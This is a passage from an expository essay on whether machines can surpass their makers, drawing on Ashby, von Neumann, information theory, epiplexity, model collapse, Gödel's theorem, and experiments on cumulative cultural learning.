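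If the designer supplied every possibility that the machine tries, a critic could say the answer had been the designer's all along. To avoid this objection, Ashby's later design used a noisy vacuum tube to supply possibilities at random. The noise does not indicate which possibility is correct, so that information has to come from testing each one. Ashby had similarly argued in *Design for a Brain* that an animal that varies its behaviour without any aim can still adapt, as long as something weeds out the harmful changes and keeps the helpful ones.

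Ashby later stated the limit in general terms, writing in *What is an Intelligent Machine?* (1961) that neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. He thereby granted Bigelow and Wiesner's point about randomness, but the limit still allows for amplification because a machine can go on receiving information after its designer has finished work. The Homeostat got its information from the swinging of its magnets, and programs that learn by playing against themselves get it from the results of their games.

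The same reasoning explains why a blind search is so slow. If one candidate in a million is correct, rejecting a wrong one removes a millionth of the possibilities and gives about 0.0000014 bits of information. A test that rules out half of them gives a full bit, and 20 such tests are enough to find one in a million. Samuel's program did well partly because it received graded corrections during play instead of only a verdict at the end of the game. The quality of feedback affects the speed of a search much more than the randomness of the trials does. Randomness still helps modestly by producing candidates that nobody has thought to list and by preventing the search from following an order that happens to leave all the good ones until last.

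The designer still has to supply a test of success. This is often easier than finding a solution, since anyone can see whether a lock has opened. It is harder when the designer cannot fully define success. A society could meet all three of Ashby's conditions and be miserable in other ways, and his machine would still stop searching there.

Intelligence may also involve more than selection. *Intelligence*, an entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it as two abilities, drawing appropriate distinctions and then choosing among the things distinguished, and observes that Ashby attended largely to the second. Samuel's program was similarly limited to weighing features of the board and could not invent new ones. Ashby could reply that inventing a feature is also a selection, from the set of all possible features. But that set is enormous, so the search would take much longer unless the machine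 had good feedback about partly useful features. The amount of selection is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a garden sieve can sort thousands of stones without being intelligent.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Ashby assumed that a person would build the selecting machine. The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself. He answered in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures survive only in a poor transcript, which Arthur Burks edited heavily and published after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

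Von Neumann observed that whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself has two contradictory answers that both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, as well as instructions for assembling it. Complexity should therefore decrease from each machine to the next. But living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and today's organisms descend from much simpler ones. Von Neumann thought biologists did not yet understand organisms well enough to resolve the contradiction, so he designed an imaginary machine whose every part he could specify.

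Von Neumann's machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, muscles that contract, devices that join or cut, and switches resembling simplified nerve cells. He had to choose parts of a suitable size. If each part could already do everything an organism does, there would be nothing left to explain, and if the parts were atoms, he would have to solve problems of physics before he could study organisation. He planned to ignore fuel and energy at first.

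Any machine made from these parts can be described by a chain of girders that works as a binary code, with a side piece standing for 1 and its absence for 0. Von Neumann's machine has three main components. The constructor, A, can follow the description of any machine and build that machine from loose parts, using up the description as it does so. The copier, B, duplicates descriptions. The controller, C, makes the other two work in the right order. Given a description of some machine X, the process is as follows:

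1. The controller makes the copier produce two copies of the description.
2. It makes the constructor build X, which uses up one copy.
3. It attaches the remaining copy to X and releases them together.

If X is the machine A + B + C itself, the result is self-reproduction. With φ(X) standing for the description of X, von Neumann's scheme is:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

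Burks added that the parent is then left without a description, and that making three copies instead of two would let it keep one.

The chain that describes the machine does not have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an endless series of descriptions, because the machine uses the chain in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without following it. The chain therefore only has to describe A, B and C. Von Neumann also denied that his reasoning was circular, since he had specified all three components for any X before he chose X to be the machine itself.

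He then added to the description a fourth component, D, which could be any device at all:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

The offspring has all its parent's components plus D. By a simple count of parts, the parent has built something more complicated than itself. But the parent already carried the description of D, so the offspring contains no information that the parent lacked. A defender of the principle that complexity must decrease could say that whoever wrote D into the description was its real maker.

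Von Neumann's account of mutation partly answers this. If a random accident changes the description of A, B or C, the next generation will usually be unable to reproduce. If it changes the description of D, the machine builds a different device, D′, and passes on the changed description, so later generations also build D′, which nobody needs to have designed. But von Neumann considered changes to only one element at a time, and in these lectures he did not work out how a series of such changes could turn a simple device into an elaborate one.

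He concluded from this construction that there is a threshold of complexity. Machines below it can build only things simpler than themselves, as machine tools do, while machines above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. If the process is properly arranged, each generation can be more complicated than the last, and he said this growth could become "explosive". He thought the threshold was probably in the millions of parts for components as simple as his, but he had no good estimate.

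### Why a more complicated machine may be no more intelligent

Von Neumann called his idea of complexity "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". He wanted to measure how difficult and involved a machine's purposeful actions are but had no way to, so he used the number of parts as a crude substitute. He thought a proper definition would have to wait for more examples. Physicists had likewise studied simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they could define energy and entropy correctly.

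The two measures can give opposite results, since a smaller machine with a better method may solve more problems than a larger one. If D is a pile of girders welded together at random, the offspring has more parts than its parent but can't do anything more than its parent can. If D is a lathe, the offspring can do something new but is no better at solving unfamiliar problems.

In a later manuscript, which Burks included in the same book, von Neumann asked whether machines that build machines could progress from simple types to increasingly complicated ones, and separately whether they could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He wrote that any answer would be of limited value until somebody defined "efficiency" more clearly. He had also said in his lectures that nobody can call a machine good or bad without specifying its surroundings. Judging intelligence as Legg and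 Hutter define it would require many varied surroundings.

His machine has no way to test whether D′ is better than D. The constructor builds whatever the description specifies, and the copier copies harmful changes as faithfully as useful ones. For the machine's descendants to become more intelligent as well as more complicated, something would have to test how well they solve problems and discard those that do worse. This could be a designer, as Ashby was for the Homeostat, or the environment, as in Darwin's theory, if better problem-solvers left more descendants.

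## What information theory and logic rule out

Von Neumann's machine could build an offspring more complicated than itself only because it already carried the offspring's description. The data-processing inequality, the theorem that explains why Ashby's machines needed a source of selection besides their designer, seems to make this a general law. Some philosophers have concluded from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic, that no machine can equal a human mathematician. Both theorems are proven, but people dispute what they imply about machines and their makers.

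### The data-processing inequality

Suppose somebody has hidden a coin in one of eight boxes, and let X be the number of the box. The entropy of X, written H(X), is the uncertainty about X in bits. With eight equally likely boxes it is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the coin. A witness then reports whether the coin is in the left or the right half of the row. If Y is this report, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has heard Y, which here is 2 bits. The mutual information between X and Y, as in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), is the reduction in uncertainty:

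I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The report therefore provides 1 bit about the coin. Now suppose a clerk who has never seen the boxes translates the report into French, and let Z be the translation. Z depends on X only through Y, a relation that mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality is that, for any such chain,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The clerk can lose the witness's one bit by translating badly but cannot turn it into two. A computer or a team of detectives working only from the report could do no better, even by guessing at random. Noël (2026) points out in *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* that processing can create new information, but not about anything earlier in the chain. If the clerk tosses another coin and notes the result in the margin, the translation contains a bit that the report lacked, but that bit is unrelated to the boxes.

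Entropy depends on probabilities, so it is awkward for measuring the content of one particular object, such as a finished program. Kolmogorov complexity does this. For a string of symbols x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, on some chosen general-purpose computer. A million digits of pi have a low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. If f is any procedure that a computer can carry out, then

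K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that does not depend on x. The reason is that one way to print f(x) is to produce x and then apply f to it.

Mutual information also has a version for individual objects, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as I(x;y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Leonid Levin proved that no computation on x can raise this by more than a constant. Random processing can raise it further, but by a result in *Algorithmic Statistics*, the chance of adding d bits about y is at most about 1 in 2^d, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits.

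### What a machine's makers put in

These results support a much better argument than the one from Descartes's causal principle:

1. The makers give a machine a program and some data. Call all of this D.
2. The machine computes from D, perhaps with the help of random numbers, and produces an output Z.
3. For any fact W about the world, Z depends on W only through D, so I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;D).
4. Apart from what the random numbers contribute, K(Z) is at most K(D) plus a constant.
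5. Therefore the machine cannot know more than its makers put in.

Hume's objection to Descartes does not apply here, because steps 3 and 4 follow from theorems.

Step 3, however, assumes that the machine learns nothing from the world after its makers finish it, which was not true even of Ashby's Homeostat. The inequality still holds for a machine that has a camera or runs experiments, but the limit is now all the information the machine has received, from its makers or elsewhere.

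Step 5 also holds only if the makers know what they put in. The developers of a language model train it on far more text than any of them could read. The model could therefore stay well within the limit and still have more facts available than all its developers together. At most, the argument limits the machine to what is in its training data.

Neither reply applies to a sealed machine whose makers have read everything they gave it. The argument still fails in this case because it assumes that having information means knowing what follows from it.

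### The factors of 8051

Carl Pomerance, who later became a leading researcher on factoring, once had five minutes in a school mathematics contest to factor the number 8051. In his account, which Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reproduces, he assumed that there must be a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He then began trying possible divisors one by one, but too late to finish. The trick was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49:

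8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Let X be the pair of factors and Y their product, 8051. A whole number has only one set of prime factors, so knowing Y leaves no uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) = 0. Pomerance did not know the factors when he read the question, and a student who found them would have learned something. But by the measure in the inequality, he already had complete information about them, and working them out would have added none.

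Pomerance was a bounded observer, a learner with limited computing time. The limit matters little for 8051, because anyone who divides it by the prime numbers in order reaches the factor 83 on the 23rd try. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits each in an instant, but no published method could recover them from their product in a reasonable time on present-day computers. The inequality doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't account for how much computing a task takes. In 1950, Turing described the underlying mistake as assuming that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it.

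*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) calculates how much information a bounded observer gains in a simpler case. Suppose a coin is in one of 1,024 boxes. The full row of boxes determines the coin's position, which is worth 10 bits. By the paper's formula, someone with time to open only 512 boxes gains 5.5 bits on average. Half the time they find the coin and gain all 10 bits. Otherwise they learn only that it is in the other half, which is worth 1 bit. With more time, they would gain more information from the same boxes.

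### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within a fixed time limit. A longer program can describe more patterns, so the data can take fewer bits to encode. The best program minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The length of this program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure the observer can use within the time limit. The average number of bits is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that still looks random to that observer.

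An endlessly repeated 01 has little entropy or epiplexity, and a list of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity. The time limit matters for the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small secret key into a long string of digits. By the older measures, the string contains little more information than the key and the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer who lacks the key and has only a feasible amount of time, the string has almost as much entropy as real coin tosses and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

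They use these quantities to address three apparent conflicts between theorems and practice. One is that a fixed procedure cannot create information, yet people learn from simulations and proofs. To test this, they trained neural networks on cellular automata, which were rows of 64 on-or-off cells where a rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly and built up much more structure. Each rule takes only 8 bits to write down, so the difference came from applying the rules repeatedly. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the same idea to physics, where running a simulation turns structure implicit in the equations into a form that a learner can use.

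Another paradox concerns order. In the older theory, learning X and then Y provides as much information as learning Y and then X. But working out two primes from their product can be infeasible, even though multiplying them is easy. Finzi and colleagues found a milder version of this in chess. They trained some networks on records that listed a game's moves and then the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The second order made prediction harder, because the networks had to work out how the position had arisen, but it also increased the estimated epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

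The remaining paradox bears most directly on whether machines can surpass their makers. A network trained to predict data seems able, at best, to match the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who imagined a model predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, but the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. To test this idea, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from tables of probabilities and hid part of each table from the network. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program generating the data never had to do.

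A program trained only on a game's rules is an especially hard case for the older measures. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training procedure is also short. The trained network's Kolmogorov complexity therefore cannot be much greater than the combined length of the rules, the procedure and any random numbers used in training. Yet the network has tens of millions of weights and plays better than any person. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game and choosing the best, so an observer with that much time would have no use for the network. For everyone else, the network contains a lot of useful information, and Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation produced it.

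This is a convincing account of why the inequality does not limit AlphaZero to its programmers' skill, but epiplexity is not a measure of intelligence. It counts all the structure that a learner absorbs, whether or not the structure helps with any other task. It can also fall as the learner improves. In a further experiment with rule 54, networks with little computing power learned many approximate regularities. With enough computing power, the best network appeared to apply the rule step by step, which took a much shorter program, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The mathematical guarantees are also modest. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows, but only as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Their larger claims rest on estimates from trained networks.

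### Imitating oneself

Zenil and colleagues accept that computing can uncover what data imply, but they emphasise that a machine which only learns from its own output has no reason to get better. Suppose a language model Q assigns a probability to every possible text, and its developers train a successor R purely to reproduce texts that Q has written. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

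where H(Q) is the entropy of Q's own output, which the successor cannot change, and D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models. The mismatch is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q. Perfect training would therefore produce an exact copy of Q.

Real training uses a limited number of texts, so the copy is imperfect. A phrase that Q uses once in a million texts will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand, and a successor that reproduces only the sample will never use it. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation learns only the frequencies in N samples from the one before, diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 samples, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left after 100 generations. This kind of loss and distortion is called *model collapse* when it happens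 to generative models that learn repeatedly from their predecessors' output.

Collapse is not inevitable. The calculation describes simple resampling, not the training of real networks, and Zenil and colleagues cite research in which keeping the old data or correcting the new data prevented the decline. Surprisingly little outside data may be enough to prevent it. In their simplest model, which leaves out sampling error, outside data make up half of the mixture in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. The model still converges on the outside source, even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half of the original gap between the model and that source remains permanently.

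Preventing collapse only keeps a model as good as its source, so improvement also needs a verifier. Zenil and colleagues say that a machine can generate nearly all of its own training material and still improve if its attempts are checked by the result of a game, a proof checker or, when the goal is a faster program, a clock.

They illustrated this with 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of binary digits. A program saw the first eight digits of a string, chose a rule that fitted them, and then updated over 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions to its evidence, it predicted later digits with 53.8 per cent accuracy, little better than tossing a coin, and identified one rule in 48. When the true rule supplied a randomly chosen digit in each round, accuracy reached 99 per cent. When the program could select which digit to receive, it identified every rule. In all three versions,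 the program's chosen rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so that fit did not show whether the rule was right.

The size of the gap is unsurprising because the true rule gave the program a new fact in every round, while the closed loop received none. The experiment therefore shows the value of outside information at least as much as the value of checking. A proof checker provides only the result of a computation and no new facts about the world, but a machine can still use that result to select which of its attempts to keep.

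A verifier for general intelligence is harder to find. The rules of chess stay the same however well a machine plays, but a machine that is getting better at science must also devise better experiments and better standards for judging its theories. If it revises those standards itself, it may make them easier to satisfy and count this as progress. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the missing step in predictions of runaway self-improvement, such as the statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", though they do not claim that the step is impossible.

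The two papers' claims can both be true because they use "information" in different senses. Finzi and colleagues write that computation creates information, meaning information for a bounded observer. Zenil and colleagues, who use the older sense, write that computation only makes existing information accessible. Another experiment by Zenil and colleagues provides evidence for the view of Finzi and colleagues. The researchers gave a program only 16 digits of each string and let it search through progressively longer candidate rules. With no further observations, averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted brought accuracy on the next 64 digits to 75 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a small neural network. The researchers had supplied a list of candidates that included the right rule, which made the search much easier than it would be in science.

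The result about copying is consistent with the detective story. A reader learns to reason from clues because the author produced the text by a different process. A model that imitates its own output already assigns the right probability to every word of it, so it has nothing left to work out. Both papers are therefore compatible with a machine going beyond its makers by working out consequences they never reached, and the data-processing inequality still holds for facts that the machine has no evidence about.

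### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Gödel's theorem of 1931 sets a limit that more computing time cannot overcome, unlike the difficulty of factoring a number. It concerns formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. Let T be such a theory that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, about whole numbers, that is true exactly when T does not prove G. If T proved G, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. Since T is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

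The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. He reasoned that any machine that proves theorems corresponds to some theory T, so it can never prove G, while a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If they are right, no machine can do everything that a human mathematician can. But a machine might still be better than people at almost everything else, so their argument would not rule out machines that are more intelligent overall.

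Turing had considered an objection of this kind in 1950, using a related theorem of his own about computers. Suppose a machine is given a description of a second machine and asked whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the second machine is related to the first in a certain simple way, the first will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing granted that catching a machine in such an error gives people a feeling of superiority, but he replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He added that each such victory is over only one machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but "then again there might be other machines cleverer again".

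Lucas's argument has a further weakness, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* T is consistent, then G is true. T can prove that conditional statement too, so to go further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that T is consistent. This is a reasonable belief for a familiar theory of arithmetic. But it is doubtful that anyone could tell whether a theory is consistent when it is complicated enough to describe everything a capable machine might prove, let alone everything a human might.

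A machine can also take the step that Lucas reserved for people. A short program can read the axioms of T and write out an arithmetical sentence, Con(T), which states that T does not prove 0 = 1. It then adds this sentence to the axioms:

T′ = T + Con(T)

A short program can take a formal theory T and add the axiom Con(T), which states that T is consistent, to produce a new theory T′. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove Con(T), so T′ proves everything T proves and at least one thing more. The program can repeat this step indefinitely, although each new theory will have an unprovable sentence of its own. Because one short program performs the whole step, the Kolmogorov complexity K(T′) is at most K(T) plus a constant. A machine can therefore write down a theory stronger than the one it started with, even under a strict limit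 on how much Kolmogorov complexity it can add.

Writing down T′ does not establish that T′ is true. The same program could just as easily add the statement that T is inconsistent. If T is consistent, the resulting theory is also consistent and proves more than T does, but the added statement is false. Nothing in T settles which addition is correct, so the choice has to rest on some other reason for trusting T. A mathematician who has such a reason already accepts Con(T) and learns nothing new from T′. Adding an axiom also does not make a machine more intelligent. It makes more theorems provable in principle and allows much shorter proofs of some old ones, but it does not provide a better method of finding proofs.

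## Experiments on knowledge passed between generations

Most mathematicians learn how to search for a proof from teachers and books. They improve a few of the methods and pass them on, much as the shipbuilders in Hume's example did. Many anthropologists think this is how humanity came to know and do far more than any one person could. If they are right, people have already made something that exceeds each of them, though it is a body of knowledge rather than a machine.

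The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the stronger claim that "we're smart because we have culture", in a commentary quoted by Bownds (2022) in *Humans don’t have culture because we’re smart*. On this view, culture gives people new ways of thinking as well as better tools, so each person's intelligence is partly the work of earlier people. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, reject the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that innovation comes from the raw power of individual minds.

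### How culture accumulates

People tend to copy whoever seems to be doing best. Their copies differ a little from the originals, through mistakes or deliberate changes, and they keep the changes that work and drop most of the others. Over many generations, this can produce techniques that nobody could have invented alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture. In Ashby's terms, the variations supply the possibilities, and people select among them by choosing what to copy and keep.

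Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, reproduced the passing of knowledge between generations in a laboratory. Ten chains of ten people made paper aeroplanes. Each person watched the others for five minutes and then had five minutes to fold a plane, and a newcomer joined every two and a half minutes. Participants could talk to one another and inspect the earlier planes, which had their distances written beside them. The first planes flew 226.5 cm on average and the tenth flew 714.6 cm. Another ten chains built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Tower height rose from 33.5 cm to 53.3 cm, though the statistical evidence for this gain was weaker.

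Paper planes from the same chain looked more alike than planes from different chains, so people were evidently inheriting designs. But Caldwell and Millen did not compare the chains with people who worked alone for equally long, and one person who folded ten planes in a row might also have tripled the distance flown.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether a technology can improve when the people improving it do not understand it. They used a wheel that rolled one metre down a sloping track in Lille. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gave 20,736 possible arrangements. The participants were university students, who chose the positions on a computer. An experimenter then set up the real wheel and released it.

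The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how good a start it gets. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin. Weights towards the top and the downhill side give it a better start, because they fall as the wheel begins to turn. Moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

Fourteen chains of five people took part. Each person had five tries at building a fast wheel, and everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Participants earned more if they and their successors built fast wheels. On their last try, the first people in each chain averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains had closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the first people's average and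 the maximum.

After their last try, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would finish first, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs tested understanding of the effect of keeping weights near the axle, and five tested understanding of the effect of balance. Participants in first position scored an average of 4.60 out of 10, and those in fifth scored 4.47. By this measure, participants in fifth position understood the wheels no better than those in first, although their wheels were faster.

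In another 14 chains, participants also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, while 18 received an irrelevant one. Inheriting a theory about one property led people to build mostly wheels that suited it, and they understood the other property less well than people who had inherited no theory.

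The clock acted as a verifier, because participants could keep a faster arrangement without knowing why it was faster. But intuition also guided their search. A chain tried only 25 of the 20,736 arrangements, and participants favoured wheels that were balanced or had extra weight towards the top and the downhill side. Derex and his colleagues acknowledged that such intuitions had certainly sped up the improvement.

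### How much the participants understood

Osiurak and Reynaud think most theories of cumulative culture concentrate on social skills such as imitation and teaching, and neglect technical reasoning. This is the ability to work out how physical objects behave, often without putting it into words. Osiurak also thought the wheel study's test was flawed. "No difference" was never the right answer, but someone who expected all three answers to be right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. This would have lowered scores all along the chain and could have hidden a modest increase.

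Osiurak and his colleagues therefore rebuilt the wheel in Lyon, as he describes in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. They wrote two tests of 24 questions without that answer and added a control group with no experience of the wheel. This time, understanding increased along with speed.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. They kept the original ten pairs but removed the "no difference" answer. Test scores rose only slightly along the chains and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. However, participants' written explanations improved over the first four positions, and people who wrote better explanations tended to build faster wheels. The researchers concluded that the test had measured the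 wrong skill, since participants had practised building wheels and not comparing them.

These later results make it doubtful that the Lille participants learned nothing about the wheel. Still, the wheels improved in all three versions even though most people's understanding was incomplete. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, grant that people reason in complex ways but object that Osiurak and Reynaud ignore how much time and energy a person would need to acquire every skill without learning from others.

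Students working with an unfamiliar wheel may not be typical of people who depend on a technology. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived for several months with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, for a study with Boyd. Hadza boys start making bows as early as age three, and hunters use bows to get most of the group's meat. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to pull, or if the string were further from the inside of the bow.

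The bow-makers understood some of these effects but not others, so no living bow-maker could fully explain the excellent weapon that generations of them had developed. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. The interviews may have underestimated practical knowledge that the men could not easily express as a prediction. Harris also warned against treating causal understanding and cultural accumulation as rival explanations, because some parts of the technology seemed to depend on understanding.

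### Choosing whom to copy

Copying preserves bad methods as well as good ones, so its effect depends largely on whom people copy. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, with 3,450 people in 20 populations over 12 generations. Each participant saw six images and had to put them into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the two images swapped places. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons.

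Most people whose method could be identified used one of two sorting algorithms that computer scientists already knew. Selection sort compares the image in the first place with each of the others, then does the same for the second place, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons. Gnome sort compares neighbours and moves a misplaced image back until no more swaps are needed, then resumes where it left off. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to describe and learn.

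In ten populations, participants could see how well members of the previous generation had done before choosing whom to watch, and gnome sort came to dominate eight of them. In the other ten, participants could not see these results, and the simpler selection sort dominated nine. Thompson and colleagues also had people practise alone for 52 rounds, the same number that four generations would complete in total. They did better than people who copied without seeing performance, but worse than those who could choose successful people to copy.

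This is good evidence that choosing whom to copy preserves difficult ideas, but it does not show a culture exceeding its cleverest member. The 150 people in the first generation all worked alone, and 20 of them were already using gnome sort, so copying spread a method that some individuals had found without help.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, used a problem that individuals almost never solved. Players made ten moves through a network, and each move added points to their score or subtracted them. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only those routes led to moves worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so the experimenters expected them to miss it. In 15 all-human populations, only one of 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others learned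 it from that person.

Another 15 populations each began with five people and three learning programs. In the five minutes people had to practise on six networks, the programs practised on 1,000 and found the strategy. All players in later generations were human. Those in the second generation saw the first players' average scores but not which players were machines, and 90 per cent chose to copy a machine. In nine of the 15 populations, at least one person in every later generation used the strategy, while in the other six it died out. About 30 to 50 per cent of the people in each later generation also described the strategy in their own words, which means many had understood it and were not just repeating moves.

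The experiment shows that a program can contribute something to human culture that people rarely find, as some programs have done for chess and Go players. But the experiment's programs did not surpass their makers. Brinkmann and colleagues built the networks around the winning strategy, so they knew it before the programs began.

Choosing successful people to learn from does not guarantee progress either. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people in 40 chains to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The colours differed only in price, and the best solution was one cheap blue nutrient for each plant. When all the plants were grey, the chains improved by about 17 points a generation, from a starting average of roughly 660. When the plants were coloured, many participants matched the nutrients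 to the flowers, such as by giving red and blue to a purple one. This cost about five times as much as the best solution, and these chains did not improve measurably.

Participants with coloured plants still chose the highest-scoring of three advisers 78 per cent of the time. But because matching colours seemed so sensible, they tried fewer alternatives, which left less to select from. Saral and colleagues compare this to folk remedies made from plants that resemble the diseased part of the body.

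### Short chains and long histories

A laboratory generation usually lasts less than an hour, and participants learn at once how well they have done. A farmer may wait a season to find out whether a new method works, and the weather may distort the result. Saral and colleagues think that quick, accurate feedback and a narrow range of options make cultural improvement look easier than it is. Högberg and colleagues add that participants in the wheel experiments worked through a computer and could not invent a new kind of wheel. They had also learned some physics at school, whereas most technology developed among people who could not read.

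The experimenters usually know the best answer, too. This lets them measure progress precisely, but means that at least one individual already understands the problem as well as any chain could. Such experiments can therefore show how improvements spread and survive, and under which conditions, but not whether centuries of accumulation take people beyond what any individual could work out. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review by Derex and others, reports that accumulation is more likely when people can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger or only partly connected.

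People can use inherited methods without understanding them, but these methods can fail when circumstances change. One of Henrich's favourite examples is manioc, a root crop whose bitter varieties can release cyanide. People in the Amazon make it safe through a long series of steps, such as grating and soaking, without knowing the chemistry. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that such copying works while conditions stay the same, but argues that someone who has to adapt a technique usually needs to know why it worked. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, a 2025 experiment in which people passed on fishing advice, supports this. Chains of participants in a stable setting mostly passed on which bait to use, and their results improved over six generations. In a changing setting, people more often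 passed on which fish to aim for, which helped their successors adapt, but many still recommended outdated bait and these chains did not improve.

Teaching general rules may help. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2026) found that people who inherited a rule of thumb explored more varied solutions than people who inherited a finished solution. This matters for intelligence because a rule, unlike a finished solution, can guide the search for answers to new problems as well as familiar ones.

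### Explorers who starved

Henrich uses historical cases to examine how knowledge accumulates over centuries. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who died in places where local people had lived for generations. Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 to find a sea route through the Arctic. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Inuit in the same region knew how to hunt seals through the ice, sew warm clothing from caribou skins and build snow houses.

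Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia in 1861, on their way back from crossing the continent. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that reduced the danger. The explorers seem to have skipped some of these steps, though historians and doctors still dispute how much this contributed to their deaths. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed and sheltered him until a rescue party came.

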